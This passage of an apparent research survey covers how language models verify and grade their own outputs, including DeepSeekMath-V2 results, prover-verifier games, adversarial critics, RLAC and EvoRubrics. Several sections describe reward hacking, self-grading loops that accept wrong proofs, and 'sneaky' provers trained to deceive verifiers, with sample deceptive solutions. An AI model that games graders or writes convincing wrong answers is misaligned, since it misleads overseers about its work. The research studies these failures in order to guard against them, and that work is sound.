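| IMO 2025 (International Mathematical Olympiad): 5 of 6 problems solved | DeepSeek's experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024: 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on a fifth | DeepSeek's experts |
| Putnam 2024, a US undergraduate competition: 118 of 120 points | DeepSeek's experts |
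| IMO-ProofBench: 99.0% on the basic problems, 61.9% on the advanced ones | DeepSeek's experts |
| 91 in-house problems: better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |
| 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist: better proofs with up to eight attempts | Its own verifier |
| Quality of the verifier's analyses: up from 0.85 to 0.96 | Its own meta-verifier |

The expert-graded results are strong evidence that the finished system could write correct proofs. The highest human score on that Putnam was 90. AI mathematics has since gone much further, with another system, Aletheia, scoring 91.9% on the advanced ProofBench problems by March 2026.

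The competition results also required a very large search. For each problem, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs to address the flaws it had found, for up to 16 cycles or until one proof passed all 64 checks. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this could cost as much as $3,000 per problem. The experts graded only the output of the whole system, so their grades don't show how much the meta-verifier or the self-assessment reward contributed.

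The results that the system graded itself are harder to interpret. The DeepSeek generator was trained to score well with this verifier or its predecessors, and its competitors were not, so part of its lead on the in-house problems may come from having learned what the verifier rewards. The rise from 0.85 to 0.96 has a similar weakness, because the verifier was trained to raise the meta-verifier's score. However, the test used new proofs, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate while its analyses improved.

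In the revision experiment, the generator wrote a proof and assessed it, then revised it until it gave the proof full marks or had made seven revisions. Average grades rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. The proofs that the generator rated highest also scored well above its average. But the generator had been trained to predict the verifier's grades, so the two would tend to agree even when both were wrong.

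Dang and colleagues describe how often such a system can accept wrong proofs. In an earlier pipeline by Huang and Yang, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly revised its proofs in response to its own grading. On 28 of 30 advanced ProofBench problems, the pipeline's grader gave the final proof full marks five times in a row. A separate grader with reference solutions judged most of these proofs completely wrong. Dang and colleagues call this a "cognitive well", in which revision removes the flaws that the grader detects but leaves a fatal flaw that it misses.

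*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, gives better evidence that revision helps. The model followed DeepSeek's procedure of writing, checking and revising, and a different model graded the results. Its score on the advanced ProofBench problems rose from 40.7% after the first cycle to 53.4% after the fifth.

The same report shows how generous automatic grading can be. The NVIDIA researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale grade each of DeepSeekMath-V2's advanced proofs 64 times. The average score was 73.8%, almost 12 points above the experts' 61.9%. They then counted a proof as 0 if any of its 64 gradings was 0, which lowered the score to 57.7%. They adopted this rule after seeing the gap, so the closeness of 57.7% to the experts' score is not an independent test of the rule.

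### Reusing parts of the recipe

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) argue in *QED-Nano* that DeepSeekMath-V2's full training process is hard to reproduce, because DeepSeek didn't release its training data or reward functions and because several stages need human judgment. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including wrong ones, and then used reinforcement learning with a frozen grader and a detailed marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for each problem. The model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, or 57% with repeated rounds of summarising and refining. A frozen grader with good marking schemes can evidently train a useful proof writer, although this one had first learned from proofs by a model that was trained together with its verifier.

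Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used more of DeepSeek's design in NVIDIA's entry for IMO 2026. They combined three versions of a 550-billion-parameter model, Nemotron 3 Ultra:

- The general version, which they used unchanged.
- A version that had learned by imitation to write, revise and check proofs, and to check other checks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the examples.
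- A version that had learned to write proofs by reinforcement learning. Its reward followed DeepSeek's, but with weights of 1 for the proof and 0 for self-assessment.

Official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal, so a strong result doesn't require the self-assessment reward. But Moshkov and colleagues didn't compare training with and without the reward, and their system relied on separate checks of every proof. The reward may still help a model that has to judge its own work.

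### How often the checkers are wrong

NVIDIA's system accepted a proof only if all 16 checks, eight from each of the two specialised versions, gave it full marks. Moshkov and colleagues compared this rule with several alternatives on 300 proofs. Three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) served as a jury, and its verdicts counted as correct. The last column gives J, the share of correct proofs accepted minus the share of incorrect proofs accepted.

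| Checks that must give full marks | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| General version, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 0.46 |
| Reinforcement learning version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 0.23 |
| Imitation version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 0.26 |
| Both specialised versions, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 0.44 |
| Both specialised versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 0.18 |

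The researchers chose many difficult, high-scoring proofs for this test, so the rates would differ on a typical batch. The model trained by reinforcement learning only to write proofs also became a much stricter checker than the general version it started from.

The strictest rule suits a search because accepting a wrong proof ends the search with a wrong answer. Rejecting a right proof only delays the search, since the proof stays in the pool. Dang and colleagues found the same with their own graders. Their strictest grader accepted 17.2% of the solutions that humans had marked down and rejected 26.1% of the good ones. When they gave it sample solutions to help it grade, it matched human scores better but accepted 26.9% of the marked-down solutions, and the pipeline did worse.

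A rule that suits a search may be a poor training reward. The strictest panel in the table has the lowest J, so its verdicts are the worst overall at separating right proofs from wrong ones. A generator trained only on those verdicts would often get no credit for a correct proof. A loose rule gives the generator more wrong proofs to learn from. DeepSeek's middle grade of 0.5 reduces the problem by giving partial credit to a nearly correct proof.

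Even the strictest rule accepted one completely wrong proof. All 24 checks, including eight by the general version, gave it full marks, although a counterexample disproves its result. For the IMO itself, NVIDIA's checkers and the outside jury each gave a total of about 32 points, two more than the official graders. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, and Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot.

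Human graders also disagree, but less. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to 2025 US olympiad problems and had two experts grade 48 of the solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

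## Prover-verifier games: training the checker against deliberate deception

DeepSeek's verifier learned from the mistakes its generator happened to make. A prover-verifier game also trains a generator, called the prover, to make mistakes on purpose. The prover earns reward when the verifier accepts something false, whereas Code-A1 rewarded its evaluator when the generator failed. The hope is that a verifier trained against deliberate deception will be harder to fool.

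Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, based the game on interactive proofs, a concept from the theory of computation in which a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a weaker but trustworthy verifier. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question and earns reward for being right. The prover sends it a message and earns reward for a "yes", whatever the truth. The two players therefore cooperate when the answer is yes and compete when it is no. The researchers wanted the game to settle into an equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by changing its strategy alone, with two properties:

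- Completeness: when the right answer is yes, some prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: when the right answer is no, no prover can.

### Why the verifier should move first

In this theory, a player moves by committing to a strategy, and the other player then finds the best reply. Suppose that half of all claims are true and the prover moves first. The prover's loss on each claim is −log q, where q is the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes".

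- If the prover's messages reveal which claims are true, the verifier answers "no" to every false one. Then q is 0 for those claims and the prover's loss is infinite.
- If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier can do no better than q = ½. The prover's loss is then only 0.69 on every claim.

The prover therefore does best by sending useless messages, an outcome the paper calls "flood-the-zone".

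A verifier that moves first can commit to accepting only what it can check. The prover's best reply is then to send a valid proof whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues prove that if a complete and sound rule is possible, the verifier uses one in every equilibrium of this verifier-first game. The verifier must commit before it sees the question, since otherwise its strategy could just be the right answer to that question. If both players move at once, there is still an equilibrium with a complete and sound rule, but there is also one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

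The researchers tested the idea on small images containing a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier could process only part of each image, at a location suggested by the prover. After training, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still rejected at least 99% of false claims, while a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. This was a toy task with an obvious way to check a claim, and the researchers used ordinary alternating updates, which only approximate the verifier-first game.

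### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models solving grade-school math problems. They wanted legible solutions, meaning solutions a reader can easily check. The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main run the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The prover was a single model prompted to play one of two roles. It tried to write convincing solutions in both, but correct ones in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role.

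Each round had three steps:

1. The verifier trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem and learns to score the right one above the wrong one. The solutions come from the original prover and from both roles in earlier rounds. A solution counts as right if its final answer matches the known answer.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning against this verifier, on a separate set of problems, with a role chosen at random each time.
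3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

Both models return to their original weights at the start of each round, so only the training data carries over.

The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score is above or below the average for the same problem and role. The table shows two invented cases, one with a solution that scores 2 points above average and one with a solution that scores half a point below.

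| Solution | Relative score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Right | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

Any solution with a below-average score earns −1, even if it does what its role requires. This departs from the researchers' theory, in which a solution that fits its role always earns more than one that doesn't.

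They also tried a rule closer to the theory, which rewarded every solution that fitted its role with the verifier's score and gave any other solution −2. This rule worked worse because the two roles soon wrote in recognisably different styles, so a verifier could score well by identifying the role instead of checking the mathematics. The first rule had the same problem in the early rounds, when a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of a round. By the last round, the classifier did little better than chance.

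OpenAI's research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives an example of how the deception changed between rounds. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In round 3, its arithmetic was right, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which put her father's age at 75.

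### How much harder the verifier was to fool

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to write wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones. This doesn't by itself show that the verifier had improved, because the helpful and sneaky roles shared weights and training for one could have interfered with the other. The researchers suspect that this sharing also explains why the helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round.

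They therefore trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role, using three different reward rules and up to 8,000 steps for each attacker. Against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded after the first round (round 0). A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4, though those attacks generally took longer to succeed. Kirchner and colleagues call these tests "far from complete". An attack that fails within 8,000 steps might succeed with more training, and they didn't try the standard methods for finding inputs that fool a neural network.

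Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. The researchers didn't tune the settings for each verifier size, so poor settings could also explain these failures.

### What people could check

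Interactive proof theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people don't do this and proposes a model of human checkers who make mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues wanted to know whether solutions that a small model could check would also be easier for people in a hurry to check.

In the main study, 75 people judged whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They made 15,983 judgments on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance.

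When the prover was trained only for correct answers, people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors as on solutions from a less heavily trained prover. The prover began solving each problem several ways within one answer, and later in training its writing became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly from round to round. By the end, they judged them about as well as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems. The game therefore kept solutions legible as the prover improved, but didn't make them easier to check than the original model's.

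The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which 10 people had one minute per solution. Their accuracy was fairly high but fell over the rounds, which would fit the errors becoming subtler. However, they saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may just have grown tired. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed, but their abstract reports the fall alongside the main study's results without that warning.

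### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. OpenAI says the helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy, and a later paper puts it at about 60%, compared with about 80% for the other prover. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

One likely cause of the loss of accuracy is that the same text has to solve the problem and explain the solution. Trying several methods may help a model find the answer, but it makes the solution harder to follow. The reward rule makes this conflict worse, because a correct solution with a below-average score gets no more reward than a wrong one. The researchers acknowledge that their measurement may exaggerate the loss, and suggest letting one model work freely and training a second to turn its work into a readable argument.

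Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this in February 2026. They first trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7b-chat, only for correct answers and then froze it. The game that followed had three players:

- A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check. It must keep the solver's answer.
- A sneaky translator sees the solver's solution and the correct answer, and writes a convincing argument for a different answer.
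- A smaller verifier, based on Qwen2-1.5B, learns from known answers to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9 |
| Helpful prover in the ordinary game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. This removes the loss of accuracy almost by design, because the translator's prompt includes that answer and an instruction to end with it. The comparison with the ordinary game is less informative, because Kim and Lee's version differed from OpenAI's in several ways, and its prover had no separate space to work in before writing its solution. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score.

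Kim and Lee ran no human study, so it remains open whether the translations are easier to check. They note that the translations became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples shows that this isn't enough to make a solution easy to check. In the example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then gave the answer as 168, without showing the addition that justifies it. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and gave the answer as 126, so the right and wrong solutions differ only in the last line.

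The faithful translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as 43% of the answers were, so it also argues for the solver's mistakes. In the paper's theory, it gets a higher reward for making even those answers convincing. The reward used in training penalises above-average scores for wrong answers but penalises below-average scores more heavily, so it doesn't teach the translator to expose the solver's errors.

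### Errors that nobody set out to produce

A perfectly sound verifier would reject every wrong solution, including those with accidental errors. In practice, a deceptive prover finds only some of the errors that the verifier would miss, and these errors may not resemble the mistakes of a model that is trying to be right.

In Kirchner and colleagues' main human study, the wrong solutions came from provers that were trying to be correct. People got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but their average accuracy could have risen because right solutions became easier to accept, even if they caught no more errors. The verifier also got better at telling the helpful prover's right solutions from its wrong ones when given equal numbers of each. But the verifier's training data included ordinary mistakes as well as deliberate ones, so these results don't isolate the effect of training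 on deliberate mistakes.

One of the three attacks kept the sneaky role but, as in ordinary reward hacking, rewarded only a high score, whether or not the solution was wrong. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to exploit this way too, although the attacker's errors weren't purely accidental because it still had the sneaky role. However, when the researchers trained verifiers on the output of provers optimized only for a high score, the verifiers became more resistant to deliberate deception only in some cases.

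Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct test in *SPC*. They trained a critic against a "sneaky generator" that replaces a correct step in a solution with a wrong one, then tested the critic on human-labeled mistakes that models had made without being told to. To confirm that a planted error was real, they had another model finish the solution many times from both the original step and the altered one. They counted the error only if that model succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

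The table compares the critic's performance on two of the test sets before and after two rounds of the game. The last column again gives J, which is 0 for guessing.

| | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps caught (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, before | 67.8 | 74.2 | 0.42 |
| PRM800K, after | 74.8 | 76.9 | 0.52 |
| DeltaBench, before | 45.9 | 64.0 | 0.10 |
| DeltaBench, after | 68.2 | 52.8 | 0.21 |

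Training on planted errors thus helped the critic with natural ones, but unevenly. On DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models rather than the short ones used in training, the critic became better overall at telling correct reasoning from incorrect, but it caught fewer of the errors. The untrained critic would have better suited a developer who mainly wanted to catch mistakes.

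The sneaky generator and the critic also have to be fairly evenly matched. After one round, the generator fooled the updated critic only 13.2% of the time, and further training on those contests lowered the critic's average on a third test set, ProcessBench, from 76.8% to 72.0%. Pairing the generator with the earlier critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, produced training data that raised the average to 77.7%.

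*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) used a similar game and then had the trained checker guide other models as they solved problems. The generator earned 1 for a wrong step that the checker accepted, 0 for a wrong step that it caught, and −1 for a step that was still correct. The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points over the best rival checker, though its individual mathematics scores imply gains of only about 2 to 3 points over ReST-MCTS, the main rival. The test for wrong steps compared each step's wording, numbers and operations with a reference solution, so it could mislabel a valid step that took a different route.

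Deception can also come from the critic, while the solver's errors remain accidental. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), one critic points out the error in a wrong solution, and another invents an error in a correct one. The solver doesn't know which critic it faces. It wins by correcting a wrong answer or standing by a right one, so it has to recheck its own work before accepting criticism.

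A method that detects planted deception may still miss errors that arise in ordinary training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had trained to write them, but no better than chance on misleading errors that Wen and colleagues attributed to ordinary training with human feedback. That contrast is now doubtful because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the training set-up. When they corrected one of the experiments, the result no longer supported the original claims.

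## Open-ended writing: critics and criteria that change with the generator

A biography or a piece of medical advice has no single right version, and it can contain one harmful sentence among ten good ones. The self-rewarding models graded such answers with one fixed rubric and no outside check. The newer systems below adapt the evaluation to the answers. In most of them, a trained model generates the things to check in an answer, and a fixed component determines whether the answer passes.

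### RLAC: checking one claim

*RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to pick out a claim in the generator's text that is probably false, and an outside validator checks only that claim. Checking every claim is slow because even a short text can contain many. Before training, an eight-sentence biography by the small model Qwen3-8B contained about 34 factual claims, a third of them false. Having a reward model score the whole text is quick, but the generator can learn to exploit that model.

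The saving rests on a simple identity. Suppose each requirement c scores R(c) = 1 if the text meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Then

(1 if the text meets every requirement, otherwise 0) = the lowest R(c)

Real critics miss some failed requirements, so passing a critic's check means only that this critic didn't find a mistake. The generator and the critic therefore have opposed rewards, as in Code-A1.

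The instructions for the critic include an example about Albert Einstein, which shows how a round works:

1. The generator writes that Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering the photoelectric effect (sentence 1) and that he was born in New York City (sentence 2).
2. The critic picks sentence 2 and names the claim about his birthplace.
3. The validator confirms that sentence 2 really contains this claim, so the critic can't win by inventing one. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia.
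4. Einstein was born in Ulm, Germany, so the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. If the claim had been true, the generator would have earned 1 and the critic 0.

Sentence 1 also contains a small error that isn't marked in the example. Einstein won his prize for the law of the photoelectric effect, and Heinrich Hertz had observed the effect itself in 1887. Checking sentence 2 can't reveal this error, so training may not correct smaller errors until the generator has stopped making the obvious ones.

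In each round, the generator wrote ten biographies per person and the critic named four claims in each. Both models learned through DPO. The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies of 50 people who weren't in the training data.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | True claims | False claims | Share true | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
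| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC used less than a fifth of the validator calls that exhaustive checking did, although this count excludes the compute used to run and train the critic. Its small lead in accuracy came partly from writing less, since its biographies had on average 0.8 fewer false claims but also 0.8 fewer true ones. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, RLAC produced more true claims and fewer false ones than exhaustive checking, with a seventh of the calls.

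The critic can only flag what is in the biography, so the generator isn't penalized for leaving facts out. The required number of sentences limits how much it can omit, but it can still write vague sentences.

### Whether the critic needs to keep learning

The researchers repeated the biography experiment with a frozen critic and Qwen3-4B. The share of true claims was 82.5%, slightly higher than the 81.7% with a trained critic. But the generator made fewer claims, about 22 per biography instead of 26.

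The validator's verdicts suggest that the frozen critic had stopped being useful. Late in training, about 81% of the claims it flagged were true. If the training biographies were about as accurate as the test ones, it could have done nearly as well by picking claims at random. Only about 60% of the claims the trained critic flagged were true, so it was still finding errors.

A reliable validator mattered more. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of true claims fell to 60.7%, just below the untrained model's 61.9%. Random verdicts have a J of zero, for which the formula from Rad and colleagues predicts no improvement.

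For programming, the critic writes a test input on which it predicts the program will fail, and a reference solution again supplies the correct output. Starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, RLAC raised the average of nine benchmark scores from 55.1 to 56.6, while training on the dataset's own tests raised it to 55.9. RLAC ran 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million when training on the dataset's tests. Much of the difference came from using 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, but RLAC also ran only about a quarter as many tests per problem.

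Freezing the critic had a similar effect here. The share of its tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. But the choice of critic made very little difference to the final programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, the generator solved 150 before training, 151 after training with the frozen critic and 153 after training with the trained one.

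### What the validator can't check

The validator is the frozen part of RLAC. For biographies, it is FactScore, an existing tool that compares claims with Wikipedia. The researchers also used FactScore to grade the final biographies. If FactScore rejects true claims that Wikipedia leaves out, the generator could raise both its reward and its test score by avoiding those claims.

For programs, the validator depends on reference solutions written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The researchers kept only solutions that passed nearly all of the dataset's tests. The generator in the experiment above started from the same model, so the program and the reference may share a mistake that those tests miss.

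RLAC therefore moves part of the problem to the validator and makes it easier. Looking up a birthplace is simpler than judging a whole biography, and neither model can change Wikipedia. However, the method suits a narrower range of tasks. The researchers expect it to extend to stories, but no reference work can confirm that a plot is dull. Another language model would have to judge that, and the generator might learn to exploit that model.

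### EvoRubrics: criteria that tell answers apart

When there is no reference answer to check against, researchers often give a frozen judge a rubric for each question. *RuACT* (2026) measured how often the criteria in such rubrics provide a training signal. A criterion that every answer in a GRPO group meets, or that none does, has no effect on the advantages. While Qwen3-4B was training on medical questions, all the answers met the criterion in 35.7% of cases and none did in 25.2%, so about 61% of the judgments provided no training signal.

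*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write new criteria as the generator changes. The system switches between two adapters on the same base model, one for the generator and one for the rubric writer. For each health question, the generator writes four answers and the rubric writer produces four rubrics. Each rubric has 9 to 11 criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A frozen judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides which criteria each answer meets. An answer's score on a rubric is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned.

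The scores form a grid. This invented example has three rubrics:

| | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Rubric 3 | Answer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Answer B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Answer C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Answer D | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | |

Each answer's reward is the average of its row. Part of each rubric's reward is the standard deviation of its column, which measures how well it separates the answers. Rubric 1 gets zero for this part because it gives every answer the same score. Rubrics 2 and 3 get equal amounts although they rank the answers in opposite orders, and this would be true even if answer D contained dangerous advice. In this example, the scores from rubrics 2 and 3 also cancel out in the averages, so the generator learns nothing.

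CURE avoided this problem because ground-truth tests showed which programs were correct. EvoRubrics has no correct answers to use, so it relies on rubrics that medical experts wrote for the training questions. Three further rewards have the same weight as the one for separating answers:

- Variety. The criteria within a rubric should differ in meaning, as measured by a separate language model.
- Similarity to the experts' rubric. The judge rates this from 0 to 10.
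- Usefulness. The generator revises its answers with the new rubric, and the rubric writer earns the average improvement as measured by the experts' rubric.

The links to the experts' rubrics discourage odd criteria but don't eliminate them. One published rubric, written during training, covers the warning signs of a severe throat swelling. It deducts 6 points for giving clear instructions on when to seek emergency care and 7 for listing specific signs such as stridor, a harsh breathing sound, yet it awards 9 points for explaining why immediate medical evaluation matters. This may be partly because the prompt for writing rubrics requires roughly equal numbers of positive and negative criteria.

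### Results against fixed rubrics

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The first two columns show the percentage of available points the model earned on two sets of medical questions. The last column shows how often it followed every part of a complex instruction in FollowBench, a non-medical test. Every reinforcement learning run started from a model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers.

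| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Imitation only | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed expert rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without expert rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

EvoRubrics did best on all three tests. Without the expert rubrics, it kept most of its gain on HealthBench, the source of the training questions, but on the other two tests it scored below both the untrained model and the model after the imitation stage. The paper describes this version as having no external supervision, yet DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, still decided whether each answer met each criterion.

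Training with fixed expert rubrics lowered the same two scores, so expert rubrics alone don't stop a model from specialising too narrowly. Only combining these rubrics with new criteria gave good results outside HealthBench.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from training the rubric writer. When Ding and colleagues froze it, the generator still did better than with fixed expert rubrics, though not as well as with the full method. Some of the advantage may therefore come from averaging over several rubrics, which gives a steadier score than using one. Removing parts of the rubric writer's reward lowered the HealthBench result from 36.6 to between 29.1 and 34.5. The researchers ran each experiment only once. EvoRubrics also took 78% longer to train than the version with fixed rubrics.

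The rubric writer showed little sign of having learned what people value more generally. The researchers had a judge use its rubrics to pick the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs from non-medical categories such as coding and chat. The judge agreed with people 51.9% of the time, compared with 48.9% using rubrics from the untrained model and about 50% for guessing.

### When the judge stays the same

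EvoRubrics changes the criteria but not the judge that applies them. Suppose the judge accepts that an answer "explains the risks" whenever the word "risk" appears. A new criterion may change which word the generator has to include, but it doesn't make the judge check for an actual explanation. Ding and colleagues used the same judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, for training and for the final tests, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. The comparison with fixed expert rubrics is fairer because the model trained on those rubrics had the same judge.

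*RuACT* uses different judges for training and testing, and adapts its criteria more cautiously. When every answer meets a criterion, another model splits it into finer ones that distinguish between the answers. The original criterion and the finer ones share the original's weight, so the new criteria can't dominate the reward. When no answer meets a criterion, the method adds it to the prompt as a hint. These hints raised the rate at which Qwen3-4B met such criteria from 1% to 91%, and the method then trains the model to behave similarly without them. Across four medical and scientific benchmarks, RuACT averaged 59.1, compared with 56.5 for GRPO with fixed criteria. This suggests that adapting the criteria can help even without training a rubric writer alongside the generator.

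*Reward Engine* (2026) presents a method for agents that use software tools. Before using a reward, the method tests it against counterexamples and repairs it where it fails. It accepts a repair only after checking it against the cases accumulated so far, then freezes the reward during use. This protects against the failures that the tests uncover, but a frozen reward can't adapt to new ones.

### ARCO: step scores that add up to the outcome

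Criteria can also apply to single steps. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, train an agent that answers questions by searching for several facts, such as when the university where Sergei Tokarev taught was founded. After each search or answer, a second model writes three criteria, scores the step on each from −1 to 1, and averages the scores to get the step's reward. To train this model without labelled steps, the researchers minimise

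(s₁ + s₂ + … − R)²

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the step scores, and R is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.

For two searches followed by a right answer, scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 fit perfectly, but so do 0, 0 and 1. The formula fixes the total but not how it is divided among the steps. The model can learn how to divide it only from other attempts and from its initial training, in which it imitated step scores written by GPT-5.4. A lucky guess also has an R of 1, so the formula pushes its score up too. The model can learn to score guesses low only because most of them fail.

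The scoring model could also write meaningless criteria that happen to produce scores satisfying the formula. A KL penalty prevents this by keeping the criteria's wording close to what the model learned in its initial training, so later training can change the scores more than the criteria.

ARCO found the exact answer more often than competing methods in all six combinations of dataset and model. It led the best of them by 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points (4 to 14 questions out of 500). A scoring model with 0.6 billion parameters worked as well as one with 4 billion. The comparison with a known answer stays frozen. It is a sound outside check for short factual questions, but it isn't available for an essay.

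### Kimi K2: learning to judge from checkable tasks

In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a self-judging loop to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. K2 writes several answers to an open-ended request and then, acting as critic, compares them in pairs. The comparisons draw on several kinds of written criteria:

- General values, including clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone without flattery.
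- Rules against known tricks. An answer must not open with a compliment or explain why it is a good answer.
- Criteria that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of request.

K2 can weigh most of these criteria against its own judgment. Moonshot first trained it to judge using preference data, then kept updating it as a critic during reinforcement learning, using K2's latest attempts at tasks with checkable results. On its website, Kimi, Moonshot gives mathematics and competitive programming as typical checkable tasks, and writing a research report as one that usually isn't checkable. Moonshot's idea is that as the critic keeps learning which solutions are right, it will also get better at judging reports.

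That transfer is the weak point. In URPO, a model trained on mathematics and code but not on preference data remained a poor judge of open-ended answers. K2 started with preference data, so the transfer was more likely to work, but this doesn't show that the later updates helped. Moonshot doesn't report a comparison with a frozen critic, the critic's accuracy during training, or how often it updated the critic. K2 was the highest-ranked open model in a public user vote in July 2025, but that result reflects all of its training.

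Some errors come from the criteria themselves, and making the critic better at judging mathematics can't correct them. Moonshot warns that its criteria may favour overconfident answers, because they penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear recommendation. It describes updating the critic but not these criteria. The critic can learn from mathematics problems which solutions are right, but not when medical or personal advice should express doubt.

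*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends this kind of judging from chat to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other finished work. It uses the judges in addition to checkable rewards, with several alternative rubrics so that the generator can't succeed by exploiting just one. Its description of these judges doesn't mention continuing to update them.

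## Critics rewarded when the revised answer is better

Written criticism can identify what to change in an answer, which a score alone can't, but it is hard to grade. DeepSeek's verifier listed flaws for the proof writer to repair, but it received no reward when a repair worked. Other projects reward a critic when the generator's revised answer is good, so the outside check only has to judge answers, not critiques.

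### CTRL: advice that makes a program pass

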